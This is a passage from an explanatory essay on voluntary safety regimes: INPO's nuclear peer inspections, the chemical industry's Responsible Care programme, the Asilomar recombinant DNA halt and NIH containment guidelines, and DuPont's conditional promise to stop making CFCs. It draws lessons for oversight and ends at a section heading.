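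The NRC can order a plant to close, and INPO can tell the NRC what it has found. Joseph Rees, who published a book on INPO in 1994 called *Hostages of Each Other*, described the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The book's title refers to the utilities' belief that one more accident could ruin them all. That belief was reasonable, since the reaction to Three Mile Island kept the industry from expanding for three decades, and the Fukushima accident in Japan led Germany to close its reactors.

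Much of what INPO asks for also saves money. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes INPO's Jeff Place as saying that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million for 104 reactors, or about $950,000 each. A reactor that avoided one such shutdown every ten years would roughly cover its share. INPO's task is harder when the safe choice is to stop a plant that seems to be running well.

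### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting widespread safety problems at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania owned by Philadelphia Electric. Some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO found the company's response inadequate, so it arranged more inspections and meetings and sent more letters. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a restart plan, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO severely criticised it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

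People in the industry took this as proof of INPO's power, and INPO did succeed in identifying the problem and refusing a weak remedy. But 27 months passed between the first reports and the shutdown. INPO's pressure was not enough to fix the plant in that time, and it was the NRC that had the authority to stop it from running. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in other cases during INPO's first 15 years, INPO did persuade companies to shut a plant or delay starting one until they had dealt with a particular danger.

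Peer inspections clearly missed the damage at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant whose operators had recovered from a stuck valve in 1977. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel found a large hole beside it. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still kept the reactor's high-pressure water from escaping.

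The corrosion had been going on for years. Staff had seen boric acid deposits on the lid during earlier shutdowns and had not cleaned all of them off. INPO inspects on a two-year cycle, so at least one of its teams must have visited during that time, and the NRC had its own inspectors at the plant. None of them found the hole. Hidden damage to metal is hard for a visiting team to see, but the staff's tolerance of the deposits was normalisation of deviance, which INPO's evaluations of safety culture are supposed to catch.

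The NRC did no better. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order that would have closed Davis-Besse by the end of the year for an inspection of its nozzles. The company objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency's wish to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced this decision. The lining did not break before the reactor shut down, and the plant stayed closed until 2004.

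### How much of the improvement is due to INPO?

The industry's performance improved after 1979. INPO's president, Jim Ellis, told the Deepwater Horizon commission in August 2010 that a typical reactor had produced about 63 per cent of its maximum possible output in the 1980s and now produced about 91 per cent. The average reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none. The routine radiation dose to workers was a sixth of what it had been.

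It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every American operator joined, leaving no non-members to compare them with. Over the same period, the NRC tightened its rules, operators gained experience, some of the worst plants closed, and larger companies took over reactors from small utilities that had owned only one or two. Camacho mentions a 1998 model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The model provides some support, but its results depend on what its builders assumed would have happened without INPO.

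The absence of another core melt in the United States since Three Mile Island is weak evidence that reactors have become safer. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since then, so by the rule of three, the chance of a melt is below about 1 in 1,500 per reactor per year. If Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 was right and nothing improved after the accident, there was still an 80 per cent chance of no melt over the whole period. At the pessimistic end of his range, that chance was about one in three.

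The fall in automatic shutdowns is more persuasive. Each shutdown, like the one at Three Mile Island, requires safety equipment and operators to respond correctly, so fewer shutdowns mean fewer chances for staff to turn a small fault into a large one. INPO probably deserves a good part of the credit, since it measured shutdowns at every plant and passed on what the best plants did. But none of the figures Ellis gave would have revealed the hole at Davis-Besse.

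### Responsible Care, a programme without penalties

The American chemical industry tried something similar with much weaker backing. In 1989 its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and by 1990 only 14 per cent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry.

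Every member of the association had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but set no amount, so a company could have met that requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress, and in its first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason was antitrust law, which often restricts the penalties competitors can impose on one another.

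King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used the government's register of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, which gave them data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

They first weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, using the size of spill that a company must report to the government. A pound of the most toxic substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Next, for each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated the emissions to expect from a plant of a given size:

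E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²,

where s is the size of the plant, measured by its number of employees, and α, β₁ and β₂ are fitted to the data. If E is the plant's actual weighted emissions, then E − E* shows whether it is dirtier or cleaner than similar plants. King and Lenox averaged this figure across each firm's plants, giving more weight to the larger ones, and measured how it changed from year to year.

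Firms that polluted heavily for their size and type of business were more likely to be members. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in one set of tests they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms, but this version of the test relied only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members started improving faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about the same rate.

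The statistical models behind these results explained little of the variation between firms, and members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more honestly. The results also cover emissions rather than accidents, which are INPO's main concern. Accident data from 1988 to 2001 are more favorable to Responsible Care, and suggest that membership prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the statistical method.

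King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", citing the NRC's role behind INPO. From 2005 the chemical industry required outside certification, but without such penalties. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Outside inspections seem to achieve little if a bad report has no consequences.

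### Why oil companies would find INPO hard to copy

The Deepwater Horizon commission wanted the oil industry to create a safety institute like INPO. Oil companies could easily afford one and, like nuclear operators, they needed federal permission to operate. The 2010 spill had shown that one company's accident could hurt all the others. The commission also accepted that government inspectors would probably never know as much about drilling as the companies did.

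Even so, it listed several obstacles. American nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of well-known designs, while oil companies keep moving to new sites with new equipment. An inspector from a rival might learn valuable secrets about a company's technology. Executives wanted assurance that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. The oil industry was also fragmented, with small independent drillers working alongside global corporations.

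The last of these may matter less than it seems, because an accident can bring a divided industry together. Before Three Mile Island, according to Rees, each nuclear utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". But the oil companies had less reason than the utilities to fear for their survival. The government lifted its ban on deepwater drilling after less than five months, whereas the nuclear industry was still feeling the effects of its accident 30 years later.

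The commission thought the American Petroleum Institute (API) was the wrong body to run the new institute. API wrote most of the industry's safety standards, but it was also the industry's main lobbyist and had for years resisted a federal rule requiring companies to have a complete safety management system. INPO, by contrast, is not allowed to lobby for nuclear power. The oil industry nevertheless founded its Center for Offshore Safety inside API in 2011.

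*Lessons Learned* argues that self-policing can only supplement government regulation. It gives the example of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which in 2004 let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. In 2008, after the banks had badly misjudged the housing market, the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed". In offshore drilling, workers died at more than four times the rate in American waters as in European ones from 2004 to 2009, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission attributed the gap to differences in regulation and safety culture.

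### New reactor companies in 2026

INPO's model now faces a test from companies that have never run a reactor. The Department of Energy chose nine start-ups for a pilot programme that aimed to have new reactors sustaining a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. In April only one of them, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors.

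Some of the pressures that make the utilities comply are weaker for the start-ups. According to the American Nuclear Society, the shared liability pool covers only reactors of more than 100 megawatts. Smaller ones rely on private insurance and a federal indemnity of up to $500 million, so the owner of a very small reactor would not have to help pay for an accident at a large plant. The Department of Energy, not the NRC, authorises reactors in the pilot, and Place told Gallier in January that INPO had not settled its role there. The start-ups also compete with one another on design and want to protect their intellectual property, much as the oil companies do. Insurers refer to INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price, so they may still push the start-ups towards INPO.

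On 21 July TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO as an operating member. Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) describes the plant TerraPower is building in Wyoming, a sodium-cooled reactor of 345 megawatts. The reactor is large enough to fall under the shared liability pool, and TerraPower already had a construction permit from the NRC, so its decision is weak evidence of what the makers of much smaller reactors will do. Those companies may have to decide soon. POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026) reported in November that five reactor designs had achieved a sustained chain reaction since June.

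The NRC plans to inspect power plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and he told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO's inspections may be more intrusive, but utilities accept them partly because the NRC can act on what INPO finds. The Peach Bottom plant shut down only when the NRC ordered it to.

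## Recombinant DNA: from a voluntary halt to graded containment

American nuclear utilities began inspecting one another only after the accident at Three Mile Island frightened them, but in 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that had not yet harmed anyone.

The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, often different species. In 1972, a San Francisco laboratory had isolated EcoRI, an enzyme that cuts DNA at a specific sequence and leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces cut with it will join. A biologist could insert a piece of frog DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry alongside their chromosome. A bacterium that took up the plasmid would copy the frog DNA every time it divided. The foreign piece usually makes up less than a thousandth of the bacterium's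 DNA, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. But one gene might be enough to make a harmless bacterium dangerous, and the usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut.

### The Berg letter

The first warning came in June 1971, before anyone had done such an experiment. Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object to putting a tumour virus into a bacterium that could live in people. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Berg saw no real danger at first. After consulting other scientists, he postponed the experiment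 that autumn.

The enzyme EcoRI soon made such experiments much easier. At a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), described what it could do, and someone in the audience remarked that they could now combine any DNA. The next morning, the remaining participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. Only a slim majority wanted to make the request public (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*).

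The Academy asked Berg to form a committee, whose letter appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 1974. The Berg letter asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The letter urged caution, but not a halt, in putting other animal DNA into bacteria. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that paid for much of this research, to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting for early 1975.

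Berg's committee had no power to stop the experiments, and the closest precedent was an agreement among physicists in 1940 to withhold results on nuclear fission. But the people best able to do the experiments supported the halt. Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen signed the letter. One supplier shipped its enzymes with a notice that customers must not use them for the experiments the letter had named. In Britain, where smallpox virus had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people, the Medical Research Council in effect banned those experiments. The field was still so small that most researchers knew what the others were doing, which must have helped.

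### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Most were molecular biologists, and Berg had settled the final list. The journalists who attended agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one of the organisers, warned the scientists that if they could not agree, there was nobody else they could turn to.

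The participants disagreed for most of the meeting. A panel on plasmids proposed sorting experiments into six classes and forbidding the most dangerous for the time being. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked the panel's members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. The members admitted, rather sheepishly, that they had too little experience. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted to end the halt without the panel's proposed restrictions. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, dissented from his own panel because he wanted safer host organisms before work with animal viruses resumed.

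Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting precautions to match. Participants no longer had to choose between a ban and complete freedom. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted the idea of breeding bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside a laboratory.

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described how courts might hold the scientists liable for injuries and how government agencies might take over setting the rules. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers worked through the night on a statement, and the meeting approved it just before lunch the next day with four or five votes against. Watson and Cohen were among the opponents. Cohen said he could not support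 a text whose final wording he had not seen.

### Matching containment to a guess

The central rule in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) was that containment "should match, as closely as possible, the estimated risk". Because these estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", the statement called for the strictest precautions at the beginning, with changes as evidence came in.

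The estimates relied on comparisons with nature. Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes counted as minimal risk, because the same combinations could arise without human help. DNA from mammals, and especially from primates, ranked higher because it might contain hidden viruses that could infect people. A few experiments had to be postponed altogether, including work with DNA from highly dangerous germs, work with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres whose products might cause harm.

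The reasoning behind the rule is easier to see if the chance of harm is split into three parts:

P(harm) = P(escape) × P(survival after escape) × P(harm after survival).

In 1975 nobody could estimate the third term, but airlocks and filters would reduce the first, and weakened bacteria would reduce the second. If the first two terms are small enough, the product is small even when the third is close to 1. Sandia's engineers had taken a similar approach to nuclear weapons when they stopped trying to predict how a burning circuit would behave and built a barrier around it.

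NIH turned the rule into detailed guidelines, which it issued on 23 June 1976. Its announcement, NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, notes that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment:

- P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory.
- P2 added safety cabinets for procedures likely to spread droplets.
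- P3 required air to flow into the laboratory and not out of it.
- P4 required researchers to work through gloves fixed in the walls of airtight cabinets, inside a building with further barriers.

There were also three levels of biological containment. EK1 was the standard strain, *E. coli* K-12, which biologists had grown in laboratories since the 1920s. EK2 bacteria had further defects, such as a need for nutrients scarce in nature and sensitivity to sunlight and bile. No more than one in 100 million could pass on the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 required tests in animals or people to confirm the same weakness. Each type of experiment needed a particular combination of physical and biological containment. Work with random pieces of primate DNA, for example, required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3.

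This kind of safety claim was unusually easy to test with bacteria. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one in 100 million survive requires testing about 300 million and finding no survivors, and a third of a millilitre of dense culture contains that many. Large cultures were a concern because ten litres would contain about ten trillion bacteria, so even at the permitted survival rate, 100,000 could survive an escape.

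### Who enforced the guidelines

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) advised NIH on the rules and on which weakened bacteria to approve. At its first meeting, the day after Asilomar, it adopted the conference's statement as interim rules. All 14 original members were scientists. They themselves asked for lay members to be added, and a professor of government and a bioethicist joined in 1976. Each university had a biosafety committee to oversee its own laboratories.

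The guidelines were not law. Congressional Research Service (1982) explains that they at first applied only to research NIH supported. Other federal agencies soon adopted them for the research they funded, and the penalty for a breach was the loss of that funding. Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director, preferred guidelines to regulations because he thought guidelines would be easier to revise.

NIH used the penalty after Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried in 1980 to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorisation. It investigated, took action on his existing grants and restricted his chances of new ones for three years.

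The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH should not regulate the research because it paid for most of it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had the same conflict of interest, and Congress had just divided it for that reason. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the RAC, defends the arrangement in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, arguing that NIH could enforce the rules through its funding and that the committee met in public and published its records. He concedes that separation would be better in theory. Publishing the records also made NIH easier to check than the AEC had been.

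### The breach at San Francisco

The first serious test of the rules came within months. Several laboratories were racing to clone the gene for insulin, which had obvious commercial value. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, began inserting the rat insulin gene into bacteria using a plasmid called pBR322. He thought he could use it because the RAC had approved it, but NIH had not yet certified it, which was a separate step.

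The researchers learned of the mistake on 4 February. According to Yi, they kept working with the clones and showed that one contained the insulin gene. They later destroyed the clones and published a result from a different, certified plasmid. Some scientists doubted that account, because the researchers had apparently finished the work only three weeks after the second plasmid was certified. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that a Harvard group was taking considerably longer on similar experiments.

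The breach created no known hazard, and NIH certified pBR322 that summer. The mistake over "approved" and "certified" was probably honest. The decision to continue after 4 February is harder to excuse and looks like a result of production pressure. An observer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The local biosafety committee did not prevent the breach, and the public learned of it only after rumours and questions from reporters.

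### A city council steps in

On the evening NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, held a hearing on the research planned at Harvard and MIT. The city council then called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 work in the city and appointed a review board. Its members included a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business, a nurse, an engineer, a doctor and a social worker, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand.

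The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony, including debates between opposing scientists. In January 1977 it recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some added requirements, and the council adopted its report the next month. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists a city biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections among these requirements.

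The Cambridge board's review was more independent than anything at Asilomar, and the council could halt the work. It resembled the hearing that Alvin Weinberg had proposed for questions science cannot settle, except that the judges were ordinary residents. Residents had more reason to trust the rules once people with no stake in the research had examined them, although the board was arguably unnecessary because its recommendations ended up close to the experts' rules. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Because the board relied on the experts' testimony, however, it was unlikely to find an error that all the experts shared.

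### Companies that complied by choice

Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976 to make medicines with recombinant bacteria. The company did not depend on NIH grants, so the penalty could not affect it. Funding rules would likewise have little effect on a privately financed AI company. Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills to regulate the research, many of which would have covered industry, but none became law. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and legislators could not agree on penalties or on whether cities could set stricter rules.

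In January 1980 NIH added a section called "Voluntary Compliance" to the guidelines. Companies could register their experiments and have the RAC review them, and NIH promised to protect their commercial secrets. Genentech and the drug company Eli Lilly both submitted plans for large-scale production. The National Library of Medicine states that federal regulators compelled private laboratories to follow the guidelines, but Talbot, an NIH official, describes submission as voluntary. Companies still had good reasons to take part, because they would need Food and Drug Administration approval to sell a drug, and open defiance might have revived the bills in Congress.

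Genentech had also avoided the strictest requirements by paying chemists to build an artificial human insulin gene, because cloning the natural one would have required a P4 laboratory. By September 1978, bacteria with the artificial gene could make human insulin. This approach also avoided much of the danger the rules addressed, because a gene built from chemicals cannot carry a hidden virus.

Stanford had meanwhile applied for a patent on the basic technique, and Cohen argued that the university could require licensed companies to follow the NIH guidelines. Yi finds little evidence that this controlled how anyone used the technology.

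### Testing the guesses

The rules made it harder to find out whether they were necessary, because NIH had restricted or forbidden the experiments most likely to reveal a danger. Still, scientists could investigate this question at a reasonable cost, unlike Weinberg's, which would have required eight billion mice.

In June 1977, specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence on *E. coli*. They concluded that the K-12 strain was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into an epidemic germ, because it had lost too many of the traits a bacterium needs to settle in the gut and cause disease. Much of this evidence had existed before Asilomar. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists had not consulted more experts on infection, a weakness Anderson had exposed with his show of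 hands.

Two NIH virologists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, designed a more direct test. They chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, because it infects mice so easily that even a slight transfer of infection should be detectable. Their group put the virus's complete DNA into weakened *E. coli*, then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. Time's *Doomsday* reported that "worst case" experiments with tumour viruses were expected to begin in the summer of 1977, in a sealed P4 trailer behind barbed wire at NIH. A lawsuit filed in May 1977 sought to block the polyoma study, but the court ruled for the government in March 1978.

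The live bacteria did not infect the mice by either route. Some of the recombinant DNA caused infection when the researchers injected it without the bacteria, but far less readily than the virus itself. Putting the virus's DNA into these bacteria had made it much less dangerous, the opposite of what Pollack had feared in 1971.

The historian Susan Wright obtained transcripts of a meeting where scientists planned the risk tests. Grist quotes passages in which one participant warned that using known disease germs would make more scientific sense but be politically unwise, and another called the matter "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Grist adds that the weakened bacteria did give some test animals tumours and that no major journal published the result. The claim about publication is at least overstated, since Rowe and Martin's group described tumour tests on hamsters in *Science*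 in September 1979.

Wright's criticism of the design is stronger. A test with one virus in a weakened host provides good evidence that the weakened host is safe. It provides less evidence about other viruses, and little about what would happen if someone put the same DNA into a robust strain that thrives in the gut.

### How the rules came down

According to Fredrickson, the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months, but the first official revision did not take effect until 2 January 1979. NIH had promised to update them often but had not set a procedure for doing so, and opponents of the research could attack each proposed change as a retreat. The revision went through two public hearings, the second of which followed 170 letters of comment.

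The new version lowered the containment required for most experiments, exempted the safest ones and set out a process for further changes. Anyone could propose a change, and the RAC would discuss it in public after at least 30 days' notice. The RAC grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Local committees had to include two people from outside the institution. After that, NIH adjusted the guidelines about every three months, nearly always to relax them. By 1980, some of Asilomar's organisers wanted to make them entirely voluntary.

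NIH had better grounds for relaxing its precautions than the fact that nothing had gone wrong. Relaxing a precaution for that reason alone can be normalisation of deviance. The Falmouth review explained why K-12 was unlikely to cause disease. Biologists had also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so most natural animal genes would not work properly in bacteria. The polyoma results, published in March 1979, supported the main revision but came slightly too late to justify it. NIH also made its changes openly, so critics could object.

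The absence of accidents was much weaker evidence. Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. But the clones differed widely, and the guidelines had kept biologists from making the most dangerous ones.

### What the scientists left off the agenda

Baltimore opened Asilomar by setting aside the genetic engineering of people and the use of the technique for weapons, because he thought these subjects would confuse the discussion of laboratory safety. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky and, more recently, the scholar J. Benjamin Hurlbut have criticised this choice. They argue that the scientists defined the problem as a technical one, which made them the natural people to solve it and left nobody to address the ethical and social questions.

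The guest list supports part of this criticism. The organisers invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard geneticist and member of the activist group Science for the People, but he could not come, and they turned down the younger colleague he suggested. They considered but did not invite Ethan Signer of MIT, who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the research. The conference never formally discussed an open letter from Science for the People, which argued that the biologists could not regulate the work wisely by themselves.

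The discussions also left out financial interests. Stanford had filed its patent application in November 1974, while the halt was in force, and few participants knew about it. Wright stresses how much commercial interests influenced the rules that followed. Roy Curtiss, a biologist who strongly favoured caution, told NIH in 1976 that people would see the scientists writing the guidelines as having a stake in them, and urged it to consult more widely.

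Defenders reply that the conference had a more limited purpose and achieved it. Walters thinks the short guest list matters much less than the fact that scientists raised the alarm before anyone had been hurt. He argues that nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the danger, and that the caution delayed research by two or three years at most. He also points out that the RAC later brought in many of the people Asilomar had left out.

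Asilomar's defenders have the better case on laboratory safety, since the Cambridge board heard the critics at length and still accepted most of the scientists' rules. But the critics are right that Asilomar settled nothing about how people would use the technology. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was secretly starting to apply genetic engineering to biological weapons, a problem that no level of laboratory containment could have addressed.

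### Later halts in biology

Biologists have called for similar halts since. In January 2012, after two laboratories had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The US government then restricted the work through funding, as NIH had in 1976. It stopped paying for some experiments of this kind from 2014 to 2017, and a presidential order in May 2025 again suspended funding for dangerous ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and few natural predators could consume them. The scientists thought a complete mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. They doubted that any laboratory barrier or built-in weakness would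 be reliable enough when a single escape might be irreversible, so they did not propose graded containment. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, researchers debated which earlier steps to rule out as well, such as building a mirror-image version of the cell's protein-making machinery.

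## DuPont's conditional promise to stop making CFCs

In June 1974, a month before the Berg letter, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were already used all over the world. They argued that CFCs would destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. The largest producer was DuPont, an American chemical company with more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. DuPont responded with a conditional commitment, a public promise to stop or add safeguards if a stated condition is met. Frontier AI companies later used the same form for some of their promises.

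CFCs do not burn, are not poisonous and react with almost nothing, so manufacturers put them in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. The same stability makes them dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and they slowly drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

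A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule, and a free oxygen atom then releases the chlorine, which can destroy another. *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere* (Lubkin, 1975) gives an estimate of about 1,000 ozone molecules destroyed per chlorine atom before the chlorine forms a less reactive compound.

Nobody had measured any loss of ozone. Calculations put the loss by 1975 at no more than about 2 per cent, while the natural amount over the middle latitudes changed by 25 per cent between seasons. If production continued at the 1972 rate, Rowland expected an eventual loss of 7 to 13 per cent. By the time anyone could detect a loss, much more would be unavoidable, because CFCs rise so slowly that the loss would keep growing for ten years or more after production stopped. Some of the loss might last a century.

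### The terms of the promise

DuPont made its promise in an advertisement that filled most of a page of the *New York Times* on 30 June 1975. The company said it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that any of them "cause a health hazard through depletion of the ozone layer". It made a firmer promise to Congress, testifying that it "will stop production" if "credible scientific data" showed that people could not use a CFC "without a threat to health" (quoted in Smith 1998).

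DuPont did not say in either version who would decide whether the evidence was reputable, how large the hazard had to be, or how soon production would end. That left the decision to DuPont. According to the Multinational Monitor (1990), DuPont vice president Raymond McCarthy had already told Congress in 1974 that the ozone theory was "purely speculative".

The advertisement did include a rough timetable. DuPont claimed that researchers needed three years to get definitive information, and that no significant effect would occur in that time even if the theory was right. In a 1976 talk, *The Future of Fluorocarbons*, DuPont's Richard Ward said that waiting until 1978 would reduce the world's ozone by at most an extra 0.5 per cent, too little to detect. American spray cans would account for just over 0.1 per cent, which Ward compared to moving eight miles closer to the equator, where the ozone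 is naturally thinner. He wanted the government to find that harm was probable before it restricted anything.

Ward's argument was reasonable for a two-year delay. But it relied on the theory that DuPont was disputing, and the company could repeat the argument whenever it wanted another short delay.

In June 1975, a federal task force had proposed the opposite burden of proof. It recommended restricting CFCs, possibly by January 1978, unless new evidence removed the concern. Schulz (1975) explains the reasoning in *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response*. When a harm appears decades after its cause, the people who benefit may not be the people who suffer, and the damage continues after exposure ends. The task force thought that once officials had "reasonable assurance" that the effects would come, they should treat those effects as if they were already happening. Even so, it wanted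 agencies to wait for a study by the National Academy of Sciences. Schulz thought this delay was inconsistent with the task force's reasoning and probably a compromise.

DuPont's position had some support in the courts. Schulz cites an appeals court opinion on lead in petrol, since withdrawn, in which the judges held that the only convincing proof of potential harm was "what has occurred in the past", a standard that an unprecedented risk could never meet. In another case, about asbestos in drinking water, the trial judge's expert witness testified that the evidence did not satisfy him as a scientist, but that as a doctor he wanted the fibres out of the water. The scientist's and the doctor's standards are both defensible, and DuPont had not said which it would use.

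### Lost sales and abandoned research

Customers acted before DuPont did. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household sprays, stopped using CFCs. Oregon became the first state to ban them in spray cans the same month. According to NJIT's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*, the National Academy of Sciences backed the Molina–Rowland theory in September 1976 but advised postponing regulation. Federal agencies proposed a phase-out in spray cans the next month anyway, and the US banned non-essential uses in 1978. By Smith's account, American CFC consumption fell by half and DuPont lost a third of that business.

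DuPont did not accept that any of this met its condition. It continued to sell CFCs for other uses at home and for spray cans abroad. In 1980, after the Academy predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16 per cent, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the rules to other uses. DuPont helped organise a trade group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. The campaign group Greenpeace quotes the company as objecting in 1979 that "no ozone depletion has ever been detected". If DuPont was now waiting for detection, its promise had become much weaker. An Academy panel had warned in 1975 that anyone who waited for a measured loss would act too late to prevent worse effects.

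For a while DuPont's doubts looked justified. Academy reports in 1982 and 1983 cut the predicted ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont withdrew funding from its research on substitutes. Smith puts the spending at $3 million to $4 million a year in the late 1970s and nothing in the early 1980s. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) gives about $70 million for the late 1970s, several times Smith's total, and it is not clear why the figures differ so much.

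Richard Heckert, who later became DuPont's chairman, explained that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". This was true as long as ordinary CFCs remained legal. But a company that has promised to stop making a product under some condition needs a replacement ready, so dropping the research made DuPont's promise harder to keep.

Meanwhile the benefit of the aerosol ban was disappearing. *Discover* magazine's figures, quoted in *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, show that between 1976 and 1985 CFC use in spray cans fell by half from 470,000 tons, while other uses grew from 350,000 tons to 540,000. Total use therefore fell by only about 5 per cent. Rowland complained to the *New Yorker* in 1986 that "credible evidence becomes impossible to achieve" and that the industry would always ask for more time for more studies.

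### The ozone hole and the change of policy in 1986

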